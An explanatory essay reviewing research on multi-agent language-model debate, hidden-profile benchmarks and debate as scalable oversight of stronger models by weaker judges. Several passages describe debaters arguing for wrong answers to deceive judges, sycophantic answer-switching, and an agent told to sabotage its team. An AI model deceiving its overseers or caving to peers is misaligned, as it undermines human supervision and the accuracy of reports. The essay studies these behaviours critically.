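The coin example looks like an exception to a well-known result about rational disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Having the same prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Aumann notes that two people's probabilities become common knowledge if they tell each other what they are and trust each other.

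The proof is short, and it also explains the coins:

1. Let *P* be the set of all situations that fit what is common knowledge between the two people.
2. The first person's private information divides *P* into smaller groups of situations. This person's probability for the event is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, *q*₁, in every group.
3. The average of several identical numbers is that number, so the probability of the event across the whole of *P* is *q*₁.
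4. The same reasoning applied to the second person gives *q*₂. Both numbers are the probability of one event across one set, so they are equal.

The number they agree on is therefore the probability given only what is common knowledge, so anything that stays private has no effect on it. In the coin example, the only common knowledge is that someone tossed two fair coins, so the chance of a match is 50%.

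Exchanging probabilities often does reveal private information, though. In Aumann's example, two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted, and each tosses it once in private. Suppose one sees heads and the other sees tails. The first gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the second gives it 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2, the same figure they would have reached by comparing their tosses.

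But a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail also says 2/3. If that person meets someone who has seen a single tail, the right answer from all five tosses is 4/7, or about 57%. Neither of them can calculate it without knowing how many tosses the other made.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two people who keep telling each other their probabilities and revising them will always end up agreeing, if each has a finite number of possible pieces of information. They may repeat the same conflicting figures for many rounds first. The figure they settle on can differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly, although Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare.

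A small change to the coins shows why such cases are rare. Suppose both agents know that coin Y lands heads 51% of the time. The agent that sees X now says 51% if X is heads and 49% if it is tails. Its partner can infer X from that number, compare it with Y and give the right answer. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with slightly unfair dice. It adds that ordinary people can rarely infer what someone saw from a stated probability, so they need to share their observations.

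Language models probably need to do the same. The confidence ratings in *The Cost of Consensus* were far too coarse to encode what an agent had seen. In most debates, agents exchange answers and reasons but not precise probabilities, so a fact that no agent mentions is likely to stay private.

How much this matters depends on how the facts combine. Frongillo and colleagues measure the value of a fact by how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate. Coins X and Y are complements, meaning that seeing one is worth more to someone who has seen the other. Seeing X is worth nothing to someone who hasn't seen Y, because the estimate stays at 50% and the squared error stays at 1/4. For someone who has seen Y, it removes the error completely.

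Facts are substitutes if each one is worth less to someone who already knows the other. Two witnesses' accounts of the same accident are usually substitutes. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the facts are substitutes at every stage of a conversation, two rational people who nearly agree are also nearly right. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for large groups in which each member has independent evidence about which choice is better. Agreement is therefore a reasonable sign of accuracy when the agents' evidence overlaps, but a poor one when they must combine different facts to find the answer.

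### The bridge, the tunnel and the hill

In a hidden profile, the shared facts favour a wrong option and only the pooled private facts reveal the right one. This is harder than the coins because the agents start out favouring the same wrong option. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the idea in 1985 to study human groups. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarise later findings that groups discuss shared facts much more than private ones and find the right answer less often than when everyone has all the facts.

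Chance alone would produce some of this. Suppose each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time, but a fact that only one of them knows will come up 30% of the time. If each person knows one such private fact, the chance that all four facts come up is less than 1%.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns hidden profiles into HiddenBench, a test for language models. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, and that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has a school without much privacy and that a mudslide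 has blocked the walking trails there, so it looks like the worst choice.

Each leader also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The river and the dam together mean the bridge is about to flood, and the truck and the fire together mean the tunnel is impassable. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by car.

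Like the coins, these facts are complements. A river just below the bridge seems almost reassuring to someone who hasn't heard about the dam. The leaders' preferred destinations reveal little, because a leader might choose East Town after hearing about the dam or only because of the volunteers.

### Thirty per cent against eighty

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li, Naito and Shirado designed three, adapted five from research on people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only some of them. Each agent votes, joins a discussion and votes again, without being told that the agents have different facts. The score is the percentage of agents that vote correctly.

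The researchers first gave their three hand-made tasks to GPT-4.1 and to groups of four people.

| Correct votes (%) | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Own facts only, before discussion | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Own facts only, after discussion | 23.3 | 38.5 |
| All facts, no discussion | 73.3 | 60.4 |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when it had to get them from others. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last rows for people, but only 31% for GPT-4.1.

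On the full benchmark, 15 models averaged 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rising from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after it, but it scored 98.1% as a single agent with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did well alone didn't reliably do well in a group. For example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than it did alone with all the facts.

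The researchers selected tasks that had high scores with all the facts and low scores without them, which guarantees part of this pattern. But they didn't select tasks by how well the groups did after discussion, so the selection doesn't explain why the groups recovered so little of the difference.

These failures don't require sycophancy. On the hand-made tasks, over 99% of GPT-4.1's opening votes were wrong, so hardly any agent had a right answer to give up. Yao and colleagues' disagreement collapse rate would leave out nearly all of these debates, and a count of collapses and corrections would record most of them as uncorrected errors.

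### Facts that nobody mentions

A group could fail because its members never mention their private facts, or because they hear the facts and don't use them. Li, Naito and Shirado tried to separate these explanations on 18 of the tasks. In one condition, a program added everything each agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised what the others had said in each round.

| Condition (% correct) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
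|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| With a secretary | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Full disclosure in the first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Giving every agent all the facts nearly solved the problem, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. The researchers conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know but haven't said. In their transcripts, weaker models settled early on an option that the shared facts favoured, while stronger ones pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew.

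The explanation seems incomplete for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though. Adding a secretary, which can only repeat what agents have already said, raised accuracy by 54 points. Presumably, many of the important facts had come up in the discussions, but the agents had overlooked or failed to connect them.

Asking agents to disclose what they knew worked less well than forcing them to. On the three hand-made tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised their accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything they knew raised it to 46.7%. The standard prompt limited each message to one or two sentences, which may have held them back. But in the evacuation task, each agent had only one private fact, which fits in one sentence.

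More discussion and more agents didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty, though the uncertainty on these figures is large. Groups of three were right 51.4% of the time after discussion, compared with 2.3% for groups of seven. Each added agent brings another fact the group needs. If each private fact had an 80% chance of coming up, all of them would come up in 51% of groups of three but only 21% of groups of seven. The measured drop was steeper, but each larger group size was tested on only five tasks, which were different from the smaller groups' tasks.

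### Two rounds of exchange, then a decision

Li, Naito and Shirado then tested a simple procedure that doesn't reveal that the agents' facts differ:

1. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain.
3. The agents vote.

On the same 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

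The starting figures are suspiciously low. On all 65 tasks, Flash scored 55.0% after ordinary discussion and Flash-Lite scored 39.4%. The researchers chose 15 of the 18 tasks at random, so differences this large suggest that something else about the set-up also changed. With the 65-task scores as the baseline, the procedure would have added about 18 points for Flash and 35 for Flash-Lite, which is still a large improvement for a change of instructions.

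The procedure combines sharing facts with a small amount of dissent, and the experiment doesn't test them separately. Both may work by giving the others facts they need. A leader who has to find something wrong with West City will probably mention the dam, because that is the best objection available.

### Would dissent bring the facts out?

If an objection can bring out a private fact, adding a dissenter to the group might be enough. Li, Naito and Shirado tested this, apparently on the three hand-made tasks, by telling some of the four agents to be adversarial.

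| Model (% correct after discussion) | No dissenters | Four dissenters | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3 | 37.5 | 49.2, with one dissenter |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.3 | 58.3 | 58.3, with four |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | 25.0 | 36.1, with two or three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 | 27.8 | 88.9, with none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.7 | 50.0 | 77.8, with three |

Having one dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, so dissent seems to seriously harm a group that already shares its facts well. No single number of dissenters suited all five models, and anyone who picked the best number for each model after seeing these results would overestimate the benefit.

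Even the improvements don't prove that dissent brought out private facts. The evacuation task has three options, so an agent that picked one at random would be right a third of the time. GPT-5 mini's best score, 36.1%, is only slightly higher, though GPT-4.1's 49.2% is harder to explain by guessing. Hidden profiles also resemble Liang and colleagues' trick questions, since any pressure to abandon the first answer helps. Counting how many private facts the agents mentioned with and without a dissenter would show whether dissent brought them out.

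Telling the whole group to be hostile did not help. When the prompt told all the GPT-4.1 agents to be "conflictual", 1.7% of them finished with the right answer. With a "very conflictual" prompt, 25.8% did, but no group reached a correct majority. The agents apparently spread out over the options instead of pooling what they knew.

### Asking the agent who has said least

Babu and colleagues built a system, also called Consilience, that decides before each message what the group needs and which agent should speak. It contributes no evidence of its own.

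1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. A program measures how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message repeated old points or added new evidence, how long the discussion has become and whether the group is settling too early.
3. A controller, which can be a set of fixed rules or a trained model, chooses one of four requests. It can challenge the leading answer, ask for an explanation of a disagreement, ask for a new fact, or invite an agent that has said little to contribute.
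4. Challenges and requests for explanation go to the agent that disagrees most with the group. Requests for facts and invitations go to the agent that has spoken least.

The measure of settling too early is *p*(1 − *G*), where *p* is the group's average probability for its favourite answer and *G* rates the new evidence in the last message from 0 to 1. If the group puts 90% on one answer after a message rated 0.1, the score is 0.81. The measure applies only early in the discussion, when *p* is above 0.7 and *G* is below 0.3, so it doesn't apply to a group that becomes confident because the last message contained a decisive fact.

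On HiddenBench, the version with fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 models, while agents that took turns averaged 26%. The problem isn't limited to older models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the 12, scored 43% when its agents took turns, 95% when they had all the facts, and 100% with Consilience.

However, the averages may not be directly comparable. Babu and colleagues took the baseline scores from an earlier set of runs. Those scores are consistent with a denominator of 195, which is three runs of all 65 tasks, while the Consilience scores are consistent with a denominator of 45. The two sets of scores may therefore cover different tasks.

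Consilience also scored 13 points higher on average than agents that had all the facts from the start. Those agents didn't discuss the task, so part of the advantage may come from discussion. On a second set of tasks, planning group trips, even agents that took turns scored higher (50%) than agents that had all the facts (37%), so the score with all the facts wasn't an upper limit there.

The system also needs a lot of computation. Before it accepts a request, it tries out all the available ones and compares their effects. With four agents and four possible requests, that takes 4 trial messages and 16 new sets of probabilities for every message that enters the discussion. Comparing every option lets Babu and colleagues prove a limit on how often the controller's choice will be much worse than the best alternative. "Worse" is judged by the program's own measurements of the discussion, so the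 proof doesn't establish how often the group gets the right answer.

In these tasks, inviting agents that hadn't yet spoken mattered more for accuracy than getting agents to argue. When each type of request was removed in turn, accuracy fell most without the invitations to quiet agents, and substantially without the requests for new facts. Removing the challenges had only a modest effect, and removing the requests to explain disagreements had the smallest.

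### Averaging the expert away

Sharing a fact doesn't help if the group then gives it too little weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of four small models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini). In two of the tasks, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. In the third, a hidden profile, the team ranks four candidates for student president.

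The researchers either gave all the special information to one agent or divided it among the team. They also varied whether the team knew who had it. A ranking's error is the sum of each item's distance from its correct position, so an item that belongs 13th but is ranked 8th adds 5. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than that of an expert working alone.

| Extra error compared with the expert (%) | One expert, team not told | One expert, team told | Divided expertise, team not told | Divided expertise, team told |
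|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 78.7 | 81.8 | 113.4 | 110.1 |
| Lost at sea | 55.6 | 58.6 | 50.1 | 42.1 |
| Student president | 98.7 | 73.5 | 66.0 | 17.3 |

In the survival tasks, teams did about as badly when they knew who the expert was as when they didn't. The transcripts suggest that this may be because agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring. In one, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the Moon list, and another agent proposed moving it up a little as a compromise. On the Moon and student president tasks, teams did worse when they compromised more or when their experts made concessions. They did better when the other members deferred to the expert. These are correlations, and an expert who argues poorly could cause both the compromise and the error.

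In the student president task with divided information, the extra error fell from 66.0% to 17.3% when each agent knew who the expert on each candidate was. The remaining error is within the margin of error of zero. Knowing who knew what therefore seems to have removed most of the problem in this hidden profile, although Pappu and colleagues conclude that using expertise is a bigger obstacle than identifying it. The drop is only about two standard errors, so the result needs repeating.

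A general instruction to push back would probably make the survival teams do worse, because only the expert should hold firm and the others should give way. Whether an agent should push back depends on what it knows compared with its peers. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, though they didn't compare chat models with their base versions. Compromise also helped when the researchers told one member to sabotage the team. The results hardly suffered, presumably because the others averaged its bad ranking away too.

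Models also know different things because their developers trained them differently. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of stronger models, some of which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five standard tests with 100 questions each.

| Test (% correct) | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
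| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Teams that didn't know which member was the expert fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an ideal that always picks a member with the right answer. No real team could match that ideal, since a member may be right by luck. The paper's headline result wrongly extends these figures to teams that knew who the expert was. Teams that knew which member was best on each question beat the best single model on four of the five tests.

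That is better evidence for debate than the headline suggests. But nobody could use the method in practice, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the expert. Without that help, the teams scored below their best member on all five tests. Most of the gaps were two points or less and could be chance, but the gap on MATH-500 was more than ten points.

### How much there is to gain

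Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, offers a theory of how much two models could gain from each other's knowledge. It treats every possible answer as a point in a space with many dimensions and the standard for a good answer as a direction in that space. Each model can reach only part of the space. Let *K* be the better model's best score alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *η* measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. The gain from debate is then

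Δ = √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*

If the two models have the same knowledge, *η* is zero and debate gains nothing. If the better model scores 0.8 alone, debate adds only 0.006 when *η* is 0.1, but 0.2 when *η* is 0.6. Six times as much private knowledge gives about 32 times the gain, so debate between slightly different models may hardly be worth running.

The formula assumes that debate pools all the information the two models have. Groups on HiddenBench usually failed to do this, so the formula is better read as an upper limit on the gain from debate than as a prediction.

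Young also shows how rewarding debaters for winning could prevent them from pooling what they know. Two debaters take turns, and each can either contribute its private knowledge to a joint answer or argue for its own position. Suppose the joint answer scores 10 if both contribute, 6 if both argue, and 2 if only one contributes. Each debater's reward is that score, plus a bonus if it argues.

With a bonus of 3, both debaters earn 10 by contributing and 9 by arguing, so they contribute. With a bonus of 5, arguing earns them 11 each. The first debater therefore argues, the second does best by arguing too, and the answer scores 6 instead of 10. The outcome changes when the bonus reaches 4, the difference between the two scores. In this example, the second debater would still have contributed if the first had.

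The game assumes that a debater can't argue its case and share its knowledge at the same time, but in the evacuation task this is only sometimes true. A leader who opposes West City has a reason to mention the dam, while a leader rewarded for winning the case for East Town has a reason to keep quiet about the fire.

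## Does adversarial or cooperative argument help a judge more?

When a judge gives the final answer, the agents don't have to agree. Irving and colleagues proposed a contest in which each debater defends one answer to the end and attacks the other. In a cooperative exchange, the agents try to work out which of them is wrong, and either can change its answer. Researchers study both as forms of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

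Assigning each debater a fixed position keeps it from giving up a right answer, which may help if chat models concede too easily. But the debater also can't accept a correction, so the judge has to settle every disagreement alone.

### Stories the judge can't read

To test debate as supervision, researchers need judges who know less than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid a science-fiction story from the judge. One debater argued for the right answer to a question about the story and the other for a wrong answer. Both could quote short passages, which a program marked as genuine. Arnesen and colleagues later also hid the story from the judge.

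The debaters and judges were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could stop or continue. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended at 90% on the right answer would score −0.25, while one who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. This rewards judges for stating their real confidence and for not dragging the debate out.

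The comparison was consultancy, in which a single adviser was assigned an answer that was right half the time. The judge could question the adviser but didn't know whether its answer was right.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their strongest debater was GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument so that a program could pick the most persuasive. They used both people and models as judges.

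| Debaters and judges (% correct) | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | 84 | 74 |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 78 | 80 |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo debaters, human judges | 88 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo debaters, model judges | 76 | 54 |

Without any help, the human judges in the second study scored 60% and the model judges 48%, so debate helped both a lot. But a model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

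The GPT-4 debaters in the first study used evidence poorly. About 35% of the material they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. When it was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

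Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when lone advisers became more persuasive. A skilled lone adviser can leave out a passage that would expose it, while in a debate the opponent can quote that passage. In 52% of the wrong judgements that Michael and colleagues examined from human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In the debates that judges got wrong, the most common problem, at 46%, was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which should happen less often with more skilled debaters.

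All of this depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### How much the opponent adds

Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat. A judge would score exactly 50% by believing every adviser, because half of the advisers have to defend a wrong answer. Debate also gives the judge evidence for both answers, which would help even if the debaters never replied to each other.

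Double consultancy separates these two effects by giving the judge independent arguments for both answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studies how people judge AI advice, calls it the strongest baseline in an earlier debate experiment. Arnesen and colleagues' trained debaters barely beat it. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did no better when they could ask the debaters questions.

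### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a text from the judge is also an odd way to simulate debaters with superior ability, because a judge who can't follow a physics argument won't necessarily benefit from quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks, three with a hidden article and six where the judge and debaters saw the same material. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

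Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. With a hidden article, it also beat letting the judge answer alone, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest model. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, the comparison with answering alone depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

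The two judges in the middle are the most informative, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Debate helped these judges slightly or not at all. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to defend. On text questions with nothing hidden, it chose the right one 84% of the time. As a lone adviser, it convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent had to argue against whichever answer it chose, the judge caught many more of its wrong choices but also rejected more of its right ones.

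A more recent experiment removed that obligation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution and a critic is free to agree or disagree. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is right. The table compares the judge's macro-F1 in this setup with its macro-F1 when the proposer argues alone. Macro-F1 weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

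| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at this, and the judge mostly treated its objections as opinions to summarise. There are only five pairings, and the successful ones also used the most capable models, so either of these differences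 might be the cause.

Taking out the rebuttals made no measurable difference in this experiment either. A single independent critique did nearly all the work.

### Judges who start out wrong

Judges often have an opinion before the debate begins. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with differing beliefs about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

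Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

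The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but that group started ten points lower, so it had more errors to correct. Judging by the percentages, the groups probably had about 92 and 80 people, which is small enough that the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be chance. Random guessing would average 50% on these two-option questions, so 57.6% is still a weak result.

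Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Adding more judges brought back conformity. When Carro and colleagues had several copies of one model discuss their verdicts, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges who were right had reported more confidence. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. People did best when they judged separately and a program combined their votes, giving some more weight than others, which raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

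### Looking for the crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that a weak judge shouldn't have to judge a contest between stronger models. Their method, Disagreement Resolution, borrows from human mediation and has the models settle their disagreement themselves. It focuses on the crux, the premise or inference on which the disagreement depends.

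1. Two advisers answer a question separately and explain their reasoning in a few steps.
2. Each reads the other's latest answer and reasoning, lists every point where they conflict, and marks which side has the stronger argument on each point.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. If the two now agree, the discussion stops. Otherwise they repeat the exchange, for up to five turns.
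5. The judge reads the final positions. It can accept a shared answer, choose between two different ones, or reject both.

In the paper's example, the advisers have to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and say which of five values appears as an intermediate result. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7, which Claude Sonnet 4 found. GPT-4o answered 6, but its calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out a 7 and never produces a 6.

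In the first turn, Claude and GPT-4o each adopted the other's answer, and Claude described its original, correct method as too complicated. In the second turn, they swapped back. In the third, Claude kept 3/7 and pointed out the key problem, that GPT-4o's sum used only three of the four numbers, and GPT-4o switched to 3/7 as well. GPT-4o rated its confidence as high in every turn, including the second, when it returned to 6.

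The result was partly due to luck. If Claude had kept 6 in the second turn, the discussion would have stopped there with both advisers wrong. In a fixed-position debate on the same puzzle, Claude defended 3/7 throughout and raised the missing number in the fourth round, and the judge chose correctly.

### Better than debate, but not than the better adviser

Jiang and colleagues compared the two formats on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 advised on 367, and two open models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on the other 253. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

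The researchers kept only questions on which the two adviser models had given different answers, one of them correct, so the disagreements were real. In the debates, each model defended its own opening answer for five rounds, which meant neither model had to start by arguing for an answer it had rejected.

| Average accuracy (%) | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without advice | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
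| Fixed-position debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate advice | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better adviser alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall and did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. But debate was a weak baseline. It scored 49.2%, and because one of the two answers was always right, choosing between them at random would have scored 50% on average. The judges did much better with a debate than alone, but a list of the two answers would have helped them just as much.

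Separate advice is a harder baseline to beat, and it was more accurate than Disagreement Resolution for GPT-4o and Claude. Accepting the better adviser's opening answer would have been more accurate still. That requires knowing which adviser is better, but an ordinary benchmark would usually show this.

For GPT-4o and Claude, the worst results came from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude's opening answers were right on 63.6% of those 88 questions, but after the discussion the judges scored only 38.6% and 37.5%, about the same as GPT-4o alone. For GLM and Kimi, the gain over the better adviser came almost entirely from GPQA, where Kimi scored 65.4% and the judges scored 77.2% and 74.3%. On the other two sets, the judges scored within about 2.5 points of Kimi.

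Jiang and colleagues reran the test after removing questions until each adviser was right about half of the time. Trusting either adviser would then score about 50%, which makes the rerun a fairer measure of what the discussion adds. Averaged over the question sets and judges, Disagreement Resolution scored 54% with GPT-4o and Claude and 64% with GLM and Kimi. Debate scored about 42% with both pairs. Disagreement Resolution therefore favoured the right answer with GLM and Kimi, but only slightly with GPT-4o and Claude.

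All of these scores would be lower in practice. They cover only questions on which one adviser was right, and a real judge, without an answer key to select those questions, would also face disagreements in which both advisers were wrong.

### A consensus that nobody checks

The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of discussions. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, then accepted the shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, although its instructions told it to confirm that the reasoning was sound and allowed it to overrule the advisers.

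The reported accuracies imply that at least 215 of those 605 answers, more than a third, were wrong. On each of these questions, one of the advisers had started with the right answer. Each of these cases would count as a failure under Yao and colleagues' disagreement collapse rate.

We can't expect much more from a judge that gets only a fifth of such questions right unaided. But this means the judge is hardly supervising. The final answer depends almost entirely on which adviser gave in, so any sycophancy between the advisers directly affects the result.

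### Who gives way

Jiang and colleagues recorded how often each adviser kept or changed a right or wrong answer during the discussions. We can use their figures to calculate how likely each one was to switch in a given turn when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Chance of switching in a turn (%) | When it held the right answer | When it held the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 | 87 |
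| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 49 |
| GLM-4.6 | 59 | 69 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27 | 48 |

GPT-4o switched its answer almost every time, whether it had been right or wrong. Claude switched about half as often but was hardly more selective. Of the four models, only Kimi kept right answers much more often than wrong ones. This fits the better results for GLM and Kimi, and it matches Li and colleagues' finding that the direction of changes in peer debates mattered more than their number.

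Prompting models to be more or less sycophantic had almost no effect on accuracy. On 126 GPQA questions, discussions between GPT-4o and Claude ended with 85 right answers under the ordinary prompt. Telling GPT-4o to resist agreement gave 84, and telling it to be sycophantic gave 86. The same instructions to Claude gave 86 and 85. The prompts improved calibration on some kinds of move and worsened it on others, and these effects cancelled out.

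However, the sycophantic prompt instructed the adviser to flatter the other adviser into "adopt[ing] your position", not to give in. The experiment therefore tested whether flattery wins arguments, and provides little evidence about what would happen if an adviser became more or less willing to concede.

### What the theory requires

Jiang and colleagues also prove that cooperation beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the advisers are well calibrated. They measure calibration with a score *β*, the average squared difference between an adviser's stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better.

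1. The adviser chooses whichever answer it considers more likely. If that answer is wrong, its probability was off by at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to the average for that case. The chance of ending up wrong is therefore at most 4*β*.
2. With two advisers, the chance that at least one of them ends up wrong is at most 8*β*.
3. Both therefore end up right at least 1 − 8*β* of the time.

A judge who understands nothing in a debate picks the right side half the time. The guarantee is better than that only if *β* is below 1/16 (0.0625).

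None of the four models met this condition. Each model's average score over all its moves was between 0.24 and 0.27, and a model that always said 50% would score 0.25. At these scores, 1 − 8*β* is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these discussions, and the evidence for the method is its measured accuracy.

The experiment's confidence scale also made the condition impossible to meet. The researchers converted "high" confidence to 75%, "medium" to 50% and "low" to 25%. An adviser that was always right and always reported high confidence would still score exactly 0.0625 (0.25²).

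Jiang and colleagues found that the advisers scored about 0.10 on moves that ended on the right answer and about 0.50 on moves that ended on the wrong one. They take this as a sign that good calibration drives good results. But a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, which is close to the measured scores. The scores mostly show that the advisers were confident whether they were right or wrong, as GPT-4o was in the puzzle about 24.

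### Why a stronger judge may prefer a debate

The theory is more useful for explaining when each format should win. Let *q* be the chance that the judge picks the right side when the advisers disagree. In a fixed-position debate they always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is *q*. In a cooperative discussion, let *t* be the share that ends with both advisers right and *f* the share that ends with both wrong. If the judge accepts every consensus, its accuracy is

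*t* + (1 − *t* − *f*)*q*

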